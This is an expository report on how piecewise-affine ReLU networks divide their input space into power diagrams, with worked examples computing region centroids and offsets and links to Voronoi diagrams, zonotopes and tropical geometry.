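# Neural networks as power-diagram partitions of input space: what region centroids say about a network's function

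## Piecewise-linear networks, Voronoi diagrams and power diagrams

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes to fit a set of examples. Many common networks are piecewise affine, meaning they divide input space into regions with flat sides and apply a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) on each region. Even a modest network can have too many regions to list, so a compact description of their layout is useful.

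One such description comes from computational geometry. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, showed that each layer of a large class of piecewise-affine networks divides its input space into a power diagram, a weighted relative of the Voronoi diagram. Each region of a power diagram has a point called its centroid and a number called its offset. For a network, both can be computed from the weights with short formulas. Researchers have since used centroids to follow networks through training and to look for the features that networks learn. How useful a centroid is for those purposes depends on how it relates to the function the network computes, and that relation follows from one line of algebra about squared distances.

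### Layers, units and linear regions

A fully connected network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed scalar function σ, the activation function, to each entry of the result. Each entry belongs to one unit, or neuron. Unit k has a row of weights wₖ and a bias cₖ, and outputs σ(wₖ·x + cₖ). The standard activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit is on at a given input when wₖ·x + cₖ is positive, and off otherwise.

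A network with one input, three units and one output is enough to show what follows from this:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

All three units have weight 1, their biases are 0, −1 and −2, and the output layer adds their outputs with weights 1, −2 and 1. To the left of 0, every unit is off and f is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, so f(x) = x. Past 1, the second unit turns on and f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. Past 2, all three are on and the terms cancel, so f is 0. The graph is a tent that peaks at x = 1.

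An input's activation pattern lists which units are on (1) and which are off (0). A linear region is a maximal set of inputs that share a pattern. The tent network has four patterns, (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). It outputs zero on both outer regions, but they count as separate regions because their patterns differ.

When the input and output are vectors, the network has the form f(x) = Jx + b on each linear region. The matrix J is the Jacobian, whose entries are the partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and the vector b is the intercept. For the tent, J is the slope, with values 0, 1, −1 and 0 from left to right, and the intercepts are 0, 0, 2 and 0. Because the network is continuous, the maps on neighbouring regions must agree where the regions meet. For example, x and 2 − x both equal 1 at x = 1.

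A second example, a single layer with two inputs, will serve for most of the calculations from here on. It has three ReLU units:

- unit 1 has weights (1, 0) and bias 0, so it is on where x₁ > 0;
- unit 2 has weights (0, 1) and bias 0, so it is on where x₂ > 0;
- unit 3 has weights (1, 1) and bias −1, so it is on where x₁ + x₂ > 1.

Each unit switches along a straight line perpendicular to its weight vector, and the three lines cut the plane into seven regions.

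| Activation pattern | Where it holds | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1,0,0) | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | (x₁, 0, 0) |
| (0,1,0) | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | (0, x₂, 0) |
| (1,1,0) | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | (x₁, x₂, 0) |
| (1,0,1) | x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | (x₁, 0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
| (0,1,1) | x₁ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | (0, x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
| (1,1,1) | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |

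Three units allow eight patterns, but no input produces (0,0,1), since two numbers that are zero or less cannot add up to more than 1. On each region, the layer's Jacobian J is the weight matrix with the rows of the off units set to zero, and the intercept is the bias vector with the same entries set to zero. On the region (1,0,1), for example, J has rows (1,0), (0,0) and (1,1), and the intercept is (0, 0, −1), so the input (2, −0.5), which lies in this region, has output (2, 0, 0.5). The only bounded region of the seven is (1,1,0), a triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1).

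Networks trained in practice have far more regions than this. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) study a five-layer network that distinguishes Egyptian cats from tabbies in 64-by-64-pixel photographs. They plot its regions on the plane through three training images in the 4,096-dimensional input space. Even this small part of the input space contains a very large number of regions, packed more densely in some places than in others.

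### Layers as maxima of affine functions

A ReLU unit is already a maximum of two affine functions, w·x + c and the constant 0. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, built a general account of networks on functions of this type. A spline is a function put together from simple pieces over a partition of its domain, and as a rule one has to specify the partition as well as the pieces. A max-affine spline needs only the pieces:

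z(x) = max over r = 1, …, R of (aᵣ·x + βᵣ)

Here each aᵣ is a vector of slopes and each βᵣ is a number. To evaluate z, one computes all R affine functions and keeps the largest value. This also determines the partition, since each region is the set of inputs where a particular function is largest. A drawing in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a spline with one input and four pieces, which follows the highest of four straight lines at every point.

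K such splines, one for each unit, form a max-affine spline operator. The example layer is such an operator with K = 3 units and R = 2 pieces per unit. It has twelve slopes and six biases, and half of these 18 numbers are zero because they belong to the "off" piece of each unit.

Many layers besides ReLU layers fit this form, because it requires only that a layer's operations be convex and piecewise affine. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor η instead of setting them to zero, is the maximum of w·x + c and η(w·x + c). The absolute value of w·x + c is the maximum of w·x + c and its negative. Max-pooling, which image networks use to replace a block of numbers with the largest of them, is already a maximum. A convolutional layer, which slides one small set of weights across an image, is a fully connected layer with many of its weights equal to each other or to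 zero, so the same analysis applies.

Residual layers, which add their input back on to their output, take one more step. Adding a linear function e·x to a maximum gives

max(aᵣ·x + βᵣ) + e·x = max((aᵣ + e)·x + βᵣ)

which is again a maximum of affine functions, with every slope moved by e. For a single number, ReLU(x) + x = max(2x, x). In *Mad Max* (2018), the extended version of their paper, the same two researchers go through these cases one at a time and arrive at a general theorem. A network whose layers all meet the requirement is a composition of max-affine spline operators, one per layer. They also use the partition to compare inputs: two signals are close, on their measure, when they fall in the same or similar regions.

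The composition of layers is usually not a max-affine spline. A maximum of affine functions is always convex, meaning that a line segment between two points of its graph never goes below the graph. The tent function is not convex, because the weight −2 in its output layer turns a convex bend into a concave one, which forms the peak. Results about maxima of affine functions therefore apply to each layer separately, in that layer's own input space. Partitioning the input space of a deep network requires carrying each layer's partition back through the earlier layers, region by region.

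The theory covers some current architectures only partly or not at all. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, contain piecewise-affine networks as components, but their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another, and a product of two affine functions is generally not affine. Balestriero and colleagues say in their 2024 overview that their analysis does not fully cover transformers. For smooth activation functions such as Swish, they point to a probabilistic extension of the spline account that replaces the hard choice of one piece with a soft one.

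### Voronoi diagrams and power diagrams

A Voronoi diagram partitions a space by assigning every point to the nearest of a finite set of points, called sites. Aurenhammer and Klein (1996), in *Voronoi Diagrams*, trace the idea to René Descartes, who drew space as a set of convex vortices, each turning around a fixed star. The mathematicians Dirichlet and Voronoi gave the first formal definitions. Other fields arrived at the same construction independently, so meteorologists call the regions Thiessen polygons and physicists call them Wigner–Seitz zones.

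The cells have flat walls, for a reason worth spelling out because it comes back later. A point x lies on the wall between sites p and q when ‖x − p‖² = ‖x − q‖². Expand both sides and ‖x‖² appears on each, so it cancels, and what remains is

2(q − p)·x = ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

This is linear in x, so the wall is a hyperplane (a line in the plane, a plane in three dimensions) that perpendicularly bisects the segment from p to q. Each cell is an intersection of half-spaces bounded by such walls, so it is convex.

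A power diagram gives each site μᵢ an additional number, its offset τᵢ, and assigns x to the site with the smallest value of

‖x − μᵢ‖² − τᵢ

Geometers call this quantity the power of x with respect to the site. Equal offsets give back the Voronoi diagram. Unequal ones leave the walls flat, because ‖x‖² cancels as before, and the wall between sites i and j is now

2(μⱼ − μᵢ)·x = ‖μⱼ‖² − ‖μᵢ‖² + τᵢ − τⱼ

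In a power diagram, the wall between two sites with different weights is parallel to their Voronoi wall but shifted along the line that joins the sites. The two kinds of diagram are hard to tell apart by their cells alone, as the Duke University lecture notes *Delaunay Complexes* point out, and the difference shows only when the sites are marked.

Geometers usually call τᵢ a weight, which is easy to confuse with the weights of a network. Papers on networks call τᵢ the radius and the site the centroid, although the site is not defined as a centre of mass and need not be near the middle of its cell. The rest of this report calls τᵢ the offset and the site the centroid.

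### Why a maximum of affine functions is a power diagram

Suppose a unit, or anything else, computes the largest of several affine functions aᵣ·x + βᵣ. Give each function a site at its own slope vector, μᵣ = aᵣ, and an offset

τᵣ = ‖aᵣ‖² + 2βᵣ

and expand the power of x with respect to that site:

‖x − aᵣ‖² − (‖aᵣ‖² + 2βᵣ) = ‖x‖² − 2aᵣ·x + ‖aᵣ‖² − ‖aᵣ‖² − 2βᵣ = ‖x‖² − 2(aᵣ·x + βᵣ)

Because ‖x‖² does not depend on r, the site with the smallest power at x belongs to the function with the largest value at x. The regions on which each function is largest are therefore exactly the cells of the power diagram. Balestriero and colleagues state this as a theorem about a single unit of a network, and everything they prove about layers and whole networks builds on it. Conversely, any power diagram with sites μᵣ and offsets τᵣ is the partition given by the maximum of the affine functions μᵣ·x + (τᵣ −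 ‖μᵣ‖²)/2.

Unit 3 of the example layer has the affine functions x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 0. The first has its site at (1,1) with offset 2 − 2 = 0, and the second has its site at the origin with offset 0. Because the offsets are equal, this is an ordinary Voronoi diagram with two sites. Its wall is the perpendicular bisector of the segment from (0,0) to (1,1), which is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the unit switches. At the input (2,1), the affine functions have values 2 and 0, and the squared distances to their sites are 1 and 5. The squared distances differ by 4, twice the difference between the affine values, which agrees with the identity.

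Unit 1 has sites at (1,0), with offset 1, and at the origin, with offset 0. A Voronoi diagram of these sites would put the wall at x₁ = ½. The offset of 1 moves the wall to x₁ = 0, so it passes through the site at the origin.

A ReLU unit with weights w and bias c has an "on" site at w with offset ‖w‖² + 2c and an "off" site at the origin with offset 0. Because the bias affects only the offset of the "on" site and not the position of either site, changing it shifts the boundary between the two cells without rotating it.

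Power diagrams, which Aurenhammer and others have studied since the 1980s, are a very broad class, so knowing only that a partition is one gives limited information about it. According to Aurenhammer and Klein, in d ≥ 3 dimensions, every division of space into convex polyhedra is a power diagram if exactly d + 1 cells meet at each corner. For networks, the useful part of the result is therefore the formula, which gives each cell's site as the slope of the function that acts there.

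### Circles, tangents and folded surfaces

When an offset is positive, one can draw it. Imai, Iri and Murota (1985), in *Voronoi Diagram in the Laguerre Geometry and Its Applications*, start from a set of circles in the plane and measure the distance from a point to a circle by the length of a tangent, the segment from the point that just touches the circle. Let the circle have centre μ and radius ρ. The tangent meets the radius at a right angle, so by Pythagoras its squared length is ‖x − μ‖² − ρ². That is the power of x with offset τ = ρ². Points on the circle have power zero, and points inside have negative power, where no tangent exists but the formula still works. (The offset is the square of the drawn radius, which makes "radius" an awkward name for the offset itself.)

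If two circles cross, the wall between their cells lies on the straight line through the two crossing points, because both powers are zero there. If they do not cross, the wall is still at right angles to the line between the centres, at the point where the tangents to the two circles are equally long. Three circles whose centres do not lie on one line have three such walls, which meet at one point. Imai and his co-authors wanted a fast algorithm for practical questions about circles, such as whether a given point lies in the union of n of them. With the diagram this is quick, because it is enough to find the cell that contains the point and check that cell's circle.

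The second picture is more natural for networks. The graph of each affine function is a flat sheet over the input space, tilted according to the function's slope. The maximum follows the highest sheet at every point, and these highest parts form a convex surface with flat faces that meet at creases. Projecting this surface straight down onto the input space turns the faces into the cells of the power diagram and the creases into its walls. For unit 3, the surface is flat at height zero on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and slopes upward on the other, so the crease lies above that line. Aurenhammer and Klein describe how every such surface projects to a power diagram and how every power diagram arises this way.

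A third construction represents the power diagram as a slice of an ordinary Voronoi diagram in a space with one extra dimension. It lifts each site μᵢ out of the input space to a height hᵢ with hᵢ² = Q − τᵢ, where Q is any constant at least as large as every offset τᵢ. The squared distance from an input x to the lifted site is then ‖x − μᵢ‖² + Q − τᵢ, which is the power plus Q. Since Q is the same for every site, the nearest lifted site is the one with the smallest power. Sites with larger offsets are lifted less.

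### How the offsets shape the cells

The constant Q drops out because adding the same number to every offset lowers every power by the same amount and changes no comparison. In the language of affine functions, adding t to every offset raises each βᵣ by t/2, which lifts the whole folded surface without moving its creases. This is what makes negative offsets harmless. A circle cannot have a negative squared radius, but one can always add a constant that makes all offsets zero or more, and the diagram stays the same. (The formula for this shift in the 2019 paper lacks a minus sign: the constant to add is the negative of the smallest offset.)

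Raising one offset alone enlarges its cell. The cell of site i consists of the points whose power with respect to i is at most their power with respect to every other site, and a larger τᵢ loosens all of these conditions at once. The other cells give up the ground. Taveira, Lindström and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable GPU Construction of 3D Voronoi and Power Diagrams*, whose algorithm builds diagrams with tens of millions of cells for computer graphics, use an explicit formula for where the wall ends up. Its distance from site i, measured towards site j, is

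dᵢⱼ = (‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + τᵢ − τⱼ) / (2‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖)

Increasing τᵢ by 1 moves the wall between cells i and j outwards from cell i by 1/(2‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖), so walls between sites that are close together move the most.

The formula can also come out negative. This happens when τⱼ exceeds τᵢ by more than the squared distance between the sites, so that the wall has moved past site i and the site lies outside its own cell. *Voronoi diagrams and power diagrams* (Nielsen, 2016) illustrates this with a wall that leaves both sites on one side. For a ReLU unit, the "off" site, at the origin, lies in its own cell only if the bias c is below zero, and the "on" site, at w, lies in its own cell only if c is above −‖w‖². With weights (1,1), a bias of −3 puts the wall at x₁ + x₂ = 3, beyond the site (1,1), and a bias of +1 puts it at x₁ + x₂ = −1, with both sites on the "on" side. Training does not keep biases between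 these limits. A centroid describes the network's slope in its region, and there is no reason to expect an input that resembles the centroid to fall in that region.

The affine functions −x, β and x, where β is a constant, show how strong the effect can be. Their slopes put the sites at −1, 0 and 1, and their offsets are 1, 2β and 1.

| Constant β | Offset of the middle site | Cell of the middle site | Where the sites at −1 and 1 lie |
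|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | none | in their own cells |
| ½ | 1 | from −½ to ½ | in their own cells |
| 2 | 4 | from −2 to 2 | in the middle site's cell |

With β = ½ all offsets are equal, so the cells form a Voronoi diagram. With β = 2 the middle cell contains the other two sites, whose own cells lie further out. With β = −1 the maximum is |x| and the constant function is never the largest, so its site has no cell. This cannot happen in a Voronoi diagram of distinct sites, because every site is nearest to itself and so lies in its own cell.

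Imai and colleagues call a circle without a cell trivial, and they identify which circles can be trivial. A circle centred at a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon that contains all the centres, always has an unbounded cell. A circle centred strictly inside the hull has either a bounded cell or none. This is because, far out in any direction, the slopes of the affine functions matter much more than their biases, so the function that increases fastest in that direction is the largest there and has a region whatever the biases are. Whether a function with an intermediate slope has a region depends on the biases, as it does for the middle line in the table.

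The example layer's seven linear regions are the cells of one power diagram. The eighth pattern, (0,0,1), also has a site in that diagram, but it has no cell because no input produces it.

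## How one layer divides its input into a power diagram

A single unit's regions form a power diagram because the unit computes a maximum of affine functions. A layer computes many such maxima, and its linear regions are the overlaps of its units' regions. In the example layer, the triangle is the overlap of the half-planes x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Balestriero and colleagues proved in 2019 that these overlaps also form a single power diagram. It has a site for every activation pattern, and short formulas give each site and its offset.

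### Adding up the units

The proof replaces the layer's K outputs with their sum. Write uₖ(x) = wₖ·x + cₖ for the number that unit k computes before the ReLU, and let

S(x) = ReLU(u₁(x)) + … + ReLU(u_K(x))

A pattern q marks each unit as on or off. For every one of the 2ᴷ patterns, whether or not any input produces it, define an affine function:

S_q(x) = the sum of uₖ(x) over the units that are on in q

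At a given input, the largest S_q(x) comes from the pattern that includes every positive uₖ(x) and leaves out every negative one. That is the activation pattern of x, and its total is S(x), because the ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hence

S(x) = max over all patterns q of S_q(x)

The maximum over 2ᴷ patterns can be found by choosing separately for each of the K units, and the maximizing pattern identifies the region that contains x. If some uₖ(x) is zero, x lies on a wall and at least two patterns tie. Montúfar, Ren and Zhang (2021), in *Sharp bounds for the number of regions of maxout networks*, use the same identity for units with any number of affine pieces.

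So S is a maximum of affine functions, and the calculation for a single unit applies to it unchanged. The function S_q has as its slope the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, and as its constant the sum of their biases. Its site and offset are therefore

μ_q = the sum of wₖ over the units that are on in q

τ_q = ‖μ_q‖² + 2 · (the sum of cₖ over the units that are on in q)

and the power of x with respect to this site is ‖x‖² − 2S_q(x). The pattern with the largest S_q(x) has the smallest power, which proves the theorem.

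The sum S discards most of the layer's output but keeps its partition, because each ReLU bends upwards at its wall and upward bends cannot cancel one another. Bends could cancel if the sum gave some units negative weights, as the output layer of the tent network does. Positive weights other than 1 would give the same cells with different sites. Weighting every unit by 1 is a convention, and it makes the centroid the sum of the rows of the layer's Jacobian, since the rows of the off units are zero. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) uses the formulas in this form, with the offset equal to ‖μ‖² plus twice the sum of the intercept's entries.

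The theorem covers any layer of max-affine units. A layer of K units with R pieces each has Rᴷ patterns, and each centroid is the sum of the K slopes that its pattern selects. Montúfar and his co-authors draw a layer with one two-piece unit, max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂), and one three-piece unit, max(x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1, x₁ + x₂). This layer has six patterns but only five regions, because x₁ + x₂ is the largest piece of its unit only when both inputs are at least 1, and there the two-piece unit is always on.

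Balestriero and colleagues prove the layer formula in their preprint by merging two units at a time, which shows why the offsets of separate units do not simply add up. If one unit's piece has slope a and offset τ, and another's has slope a′ and offset τ′, the merged site is a + a′ and its offset is

τ + τ′ + 2a·a′

The last term appears because ‖a + a′‖² contains the product of the two slopes. In the example layer, the "on" pieces of units 1 and 3 have offsets 1 and 0, and their weight vectors have inner product 1, so the pattern (1,0,1) has offset 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. (The preprint's appendix switches the sign convention for offsets partway through this calculation. The formula in the theorem itself is correct.)

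A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Balestriero and colleagues asked what power diagrams add, since it was already obvious that ReLU networks cut their input space into convex polytopes. Another thought the theorems followed straightforwardly from the geometry, but was surprised that nobody had studied the subject thoroughly. The shapes of a ReLU layer's cells were indeed already known, since K hyperplanes determine them, but the theorem also gives each cell a vector and a number, which can be computed without knowing any of the other cells.

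### The example layer in full

The example layer has weight vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) and biases 0, 0 and −1. The table lists the centroid and offset of each of its eight patterns. The last two columns show the results of applying them to the input x = (0.2, 0.3).

| Activation pattern | Centroid | Sum of biases | Offset | Squared distance from x to centroid | Power of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
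| (0,0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| (1,0,0) | (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.27 |
| (0,1,0) | (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | −0.47 |
| (1,1,0) | (1,1) | 0 | 2 | 1.13 | −0.87 |
| (0,0,1) | (1,1) | −1 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| (1,0,1) | (2,1) | −1 | 3 | 3.73 | 0.73 |
| (0,1,1) | (1,2) | −1 | 3 | 3.53 | 0.53 |
| (1,1,1) | (2,2) | −1 | 6 | 6.13 | 0.13 |

The smallest power is −0.87, for the pattern (1,1,0). This pattern is correct because the units compute 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5 before the ReLU, so units 1 and 2 are on and unit 3 is off. The power also agrees with the general expression, ‖x‖² − 2S(x) = 0.13 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.87. Without the offsets, x would be assigned to the region with the nearest centroid, which is (0,0,0), where the centroid is at the origin and every unit is off. The correct centroid, (1,1), is farther from x than three others.

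The patterns (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) share the centroid (1,1), because the weight vectors of units 1 and 2 add up to the weight vector of unit 3. Every input is equally far from the two sites, so only the offsets matter. The power for (0,0,1) is always higher by 2, so that pattern has a site but no cell. In any layer, when several patterns have the same centroid, only the one with the largest sum of biases can have a cell.

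The centroid of the triangular region (1,1,0) is (1,1), which lies outside the triangle, in the region where all three units are on, so inputs near that centroid do not belong to (1,1,0). The region where all three units are on also contains its own centroid, (2,2), and two others, (2,1) and (1,2). The triangle's three corners are the centroids of the patterns (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0).

A centroid μ_q lies in its own cell if the layer, given μ_q as input, produces the pattern q. This requires wₖ·μ_q + cₖ > 0 for every on unit and wₖ·μ_q + cₖ ≤ 0 for every off unit. The centroid (1,1) of the pattern (1,1,0) lies outside its cell, because unit 3 computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 there and switches on. There is one condition per unit, and failing any of them puts the centroid outside. This fits the remark by Walker, Roddenberry and their co-authors that a centroid in a network's partition is likely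 to lie outside its polytope.

Changing the activation function can move the centroids without moving the walls. If the three units computed absolute values instead of ReLUs, they would bend along the same three lines and produce the same seven regions. But a unit that is off in the ReLU layer would contribute −wₖ instead of zero, so each centroid would move from μ_q to 2μ_q − (2,2), and the triangle's centroid would be the origin.

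### Neighbouring cells differ by one weight vector

When two cells share a wall, their activation patterns differ only in the unit k whose hyperplane contains the wall (unless two units switch on the same hyperplane). Crossing the wall in the direction of wₖ turns unit k on and adds wₖ to the centroid, so the difference between the two centroids is perpendicular to the wall. The general formula for a wall between two sites gives the same hyperplane. When τ_q is ‖μ_q‖² plus twice the sum of the active units' biases, the squared lengths cancel and leave wₖ·x = −cₖ.

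The triangle has centroid (1,1) and three neighbours. Crossing x₁ = 0 subtracts (1,0) from the centroid, giving (0,1). Crossing x₂ = 0 subtracts (0,1), giving (1,0). Crossing x₁ + x₂ = 1 adds (1,1), giving (2,2). The distance between neighbouring centroids is the length of the weight vector of the unit whose line separates the cells, so it measures how sharply the layer's summed output bends at that line. This distance does not depend on the biases or the sizes of the cells.

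For cells further apart, a weaker statement holds. If x and y are two inputs with centroids μ(x) and μ(y), then

(μ(x) − μ(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0

because each unit that is on at x and off at y contributes wₖ·(x − y), which is positive, and a unit that switches the other way contributes a positive amount too. For example, the inputs (2, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.3) differ by (1.8, −0.8), their centroids (2,1) and (1,1) differ by (1,0), and the product is 1.8. Moving through a layer's input space in some direction thus never moves the centroid backwards along that direction. This relies on S being convex, so it does not extend to a deep network as a whole.

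In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use the wall property to connect lines of centroids to parallel walls. If the centroids of a sequence of adjacent cells in a layer's input space lie on one straight line, the differences between consecutive centroids are all multiples of the same direction, so the walls between the cells are perpendicular to that direction and therefore parallel. In a ReLU layer this happens when the units that switch between these cells have parallel weight vectors. In the example layer, the path from (0,0,0) through (1,0,0) and (1,0,1) to (1,1,1) has centroids (0,0), (1,0), (2,1) and (2,2). These do not lie on one line, and the three walls along the path have different directions.

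Aurenhammer and Klein note that cutting a power diagram with a hyperplane gives another power diagram. This matters because people usually look at a network's regions on a plane through a much larger input space. Suppose a site μ is at distance h from the slice, and μ′ is the nearest point to it on the slice. For every x on the slice, the Pythagorean theorem gives ‖x − μ‖² = ‖x − μ′‖² + h², so the new site is μ′ and the new offset is τ − h². On the line x₂ = 0.3 in the example layer, the pattern (1,1,0) gets a site at x₁ = 1 with offset 2 − 0.49 = 1.51, and (1,1,1) gets a site at x₁ = 2 with offset 6 − 2.89 = 3.11. The wall between them is at x₁ = 0.7, where unit 3 switches on.

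### Centroids as the corners of a projected cube

Each of the 2ᴷ patterns is a list of K zeros and ones, so the patterns are the corners of a K-dimensional cube. The centroid formula is a linear map that sends each corner to its centroid, which is a sum of weight vectors. The image of the whole cube under this map is called a zonotope. It is also the set of all sums formed by taking one point from each of K line segments, where unit k contributes the segment from the origin to wₖ.

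In the example, the map flattens a three-dimensional cube onto the plane. The outline is a hexagon with corners (0,0), (1,0), (2,1), (2,2), (1,2) and (0,1). The other two corners of the cube, (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), both land on (1,1), in the middle. The six centroids on the outline belong to the six unbounded regions, which matches what Imai and colleagues proved about circles whose centres lie at the corners of the convex hull. The centroid in the middle belongs to the triangle. The centroids are symmetric about a common midpoint, because switching every unit to the opposite state turns the centroid μ_q into the sum of all the weight vectors minus μ_q.

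Raising each centroid to a height equal to its sum of biases shows which patterns have a cell. The raised points are the images of a cube's corners in another projected cube, which has one more dimension and is generated by the segments from the origin to (wₖ, cₖ). A pattern has a cell exactly when its raised point is a corner of this projected cube that is visible from above. In the example, (1,1,0) sits at height 0 above (1,1), and (0,0,1) sits directly below it at height −1, so (0,0,1) has no cell.

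If the bias of unit 3 is negative, the point for (1,1,0) is higher than the point for (0,0,1), and the layer has a triangle where only units 1 and 2 are on. If the bias is positive, the point for (0,0,1) is higher, and only unit 3 is on in the triangle. If the bias is zero, the two points coincide in the middle of a flat face, so neither is a corner. The three lines then all pass through the origin, and only the six unbounded regions remain.

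This picture also gives a count. According to Montúfar and colleagues, a result by Buck puts the largest number of regions that m hyperplanes can cut out of n-dimensional space at

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n)

where C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m hyperplanes, and the largest number of bounded regions at C(m−1, n). Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, one of them bounded, as in the example. Twenty lines in the plane give at most 211 regions, although twenty units have 1,048,576 patterns. When the input has far fewer dimensions than the layer has units, almost all sites have no cell.

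Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, had already reached the same zonotope from algebra. Tropical algebra replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with ordinary addition. Write ⊕ for the maximum and ⊙ for the sum. The monomial c ⊙ x₁ᵃ ⊙ x₂ᵇ then stands for c + ax₁ + bx₂, which is an affine function, and a tropical polynomial is a maximum of affine functions. In this notation, the summed output of the example layer is a product of three factors, one per unit:

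S = (0 ⊕ x₁) ⊙ (0 ⊕ x₂) ⊙ (0 ⊕ (−1) ⊙ x₁ ⊙ x₂)

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one per pattern. The patterns (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) give x₁ ⊙ x₂ and (−1) ⊙ x₁ ⊙ x₂. Collecting these like terms keeps only the one with the larger coefficient, x₁ ⊙ x₂, and so removes (0,0,1), the pattern without a cell. The exponents of each term are the coordinates of a centroid, and the coefficient is the sum of biases. For a single layer, the tropical polynomial and the power diagram therefore contain the same information, and τ_q is the squared length of the exponent vector plus twice the coefficient.

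In their tropical account, Zhang and his co-authors restrict the weights to integers, so that the powers are whole numbers as in ordinary algebra. They argue that this loses little, because real weights can be approximated by fractions and then scaled up. They handle negative weights by writing each unit as a difference of two tropical polynomials. The centroid formulas need neither step, but the tropical account makes an existing theory of polytopes available, and Zhang and his co-authors' count of a zonotope's upper corners is the same sum as Buck's. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* acknowledges earlier tropical work on layers, but the paper it cites for this is an unrelated one by a different Zhang.

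*Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025), an overview of algebraic methods for networks, lists later studies that use such polytopes to determine which sets of weights produce the same function. *TropNNC* (2024) uses the same geometry to compress trained networks. It scales each hidden unit's segment by the size of the unit's output weight, so for each output, the units with positive weights form one zonotope and those with negative weights form another. The layer centroid doesn't depend on the output weights, so it needs only one zonotope.

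### How constraints on the weights shape the cells

The centroids are sums of weight vectors, and each wall is perpendicular to a weight vector, so any restriction on the weights restricts the cells. Balestriero and colleagues give two simple cases in the preprint. If every weight vector has a single nonzero entry, all walls are parallel to the coordinate axes and the cells are boxes, some of them unbounded. If the entries of each weight vector differ only in sign, the walls run diagonally. In the example layer, the weight vectors of units 1 and 2 each have a single nonzero entry and that of unit 3 has equal entries, so two walls are parallel to the axes and one is diagonal.

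When a weight matrix has low rank, its weight vectors span only a few dimensions. All centroids lie in that span, and every cell extends without limit in the directions perpendicular to it, because moving in those directions changes none of the uₖ. At rank 1, all the walls are parallel and the biases only shift them, so the cells are slabs, and K units make at most K + 1 of them. More generally, the rank replaces the input dimension in Buck's formula, so 20 units can make at most 21 cells at rank 1, 211 at rank 2 and 1,351 at rank 3, however many inputs the layer has.

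The weight matrix of the tent network's hidden layer has rank 1. The layer's three units all have weight 1, with biases 0, −1 and −2, and only four of its eight patterns have cells, with centroids 0, 1, 2 and 3. Three patterns share the centroid 1, with offsets 1 for (1,0,0), −1 for (0,1,0) and −3 for (0,0,1), and only (1,0,0) has a cell because its offset is the largest. Three patterns also share the centroid 2, and only (1,1,0) has a cell for the same reason.

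If the weight vectors are instead orthogonal, the walls are also at right angles, all 2ᴷ patterns have cells, and the centroids are the corners of a K-dimensional box. The terms 2a·a′ in the merged offsets vanish, so the offset of a pattern is the sum of ‖wₖ‖² + 2cₖ over the units that are on. If each bias cₖ equals −½‖wₖ‖², every offset is zero and the power diagram becomes an ordinary Voronoi diagram. For example, if a layer has two units with weights (1,0) and (0,1) and biases −½, its centroids are the corners of the unit square, and it assigns each input to the nearest one.

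Both conditions are needed for this, as shown by adding a third unit to the example layer, with weights (1,1) and bias −1. On its own, unit 3 has a Voronoi diagram. In the layer, however, the pattern (1,0,1) has offset 5 − 3 = 2, while (0,0,0) has offset 0. The extra 2 comes from the inner product of the weight vectors of units 1 and 3. Three nonzero vectors in the plane cannot all be orthogonal to each other, and neither can the nonzero weight vectors of any ReLU layer with more units than inputs.

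With orthogonal weights, the other units' weight vectors add nothing to wₖ·μ_q, so the test for whether a centroid lies in its own cell only involves checking each unit's bias separately. If every unit's bias lies between −‖wₖ‖² and 0, every centroid lies in its own cell or on its boundary. Without orthogonality, biases in this range do not guarantee this. In the example layer, all three biases are in the range, but the triangle's centroid lies outside the triangle.

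### Finding the right cell among exponentially many

A layer with 100 inputs and 100 units finds the cell of an input whenever it processes one, using only 100 × 100 = 10,000 multiplications. The direct method for a general power diagram is to compute the input's power with respect to every site, which would be impossible here because the layer has 2¹⁰⁰ sites, about 10³⁰.

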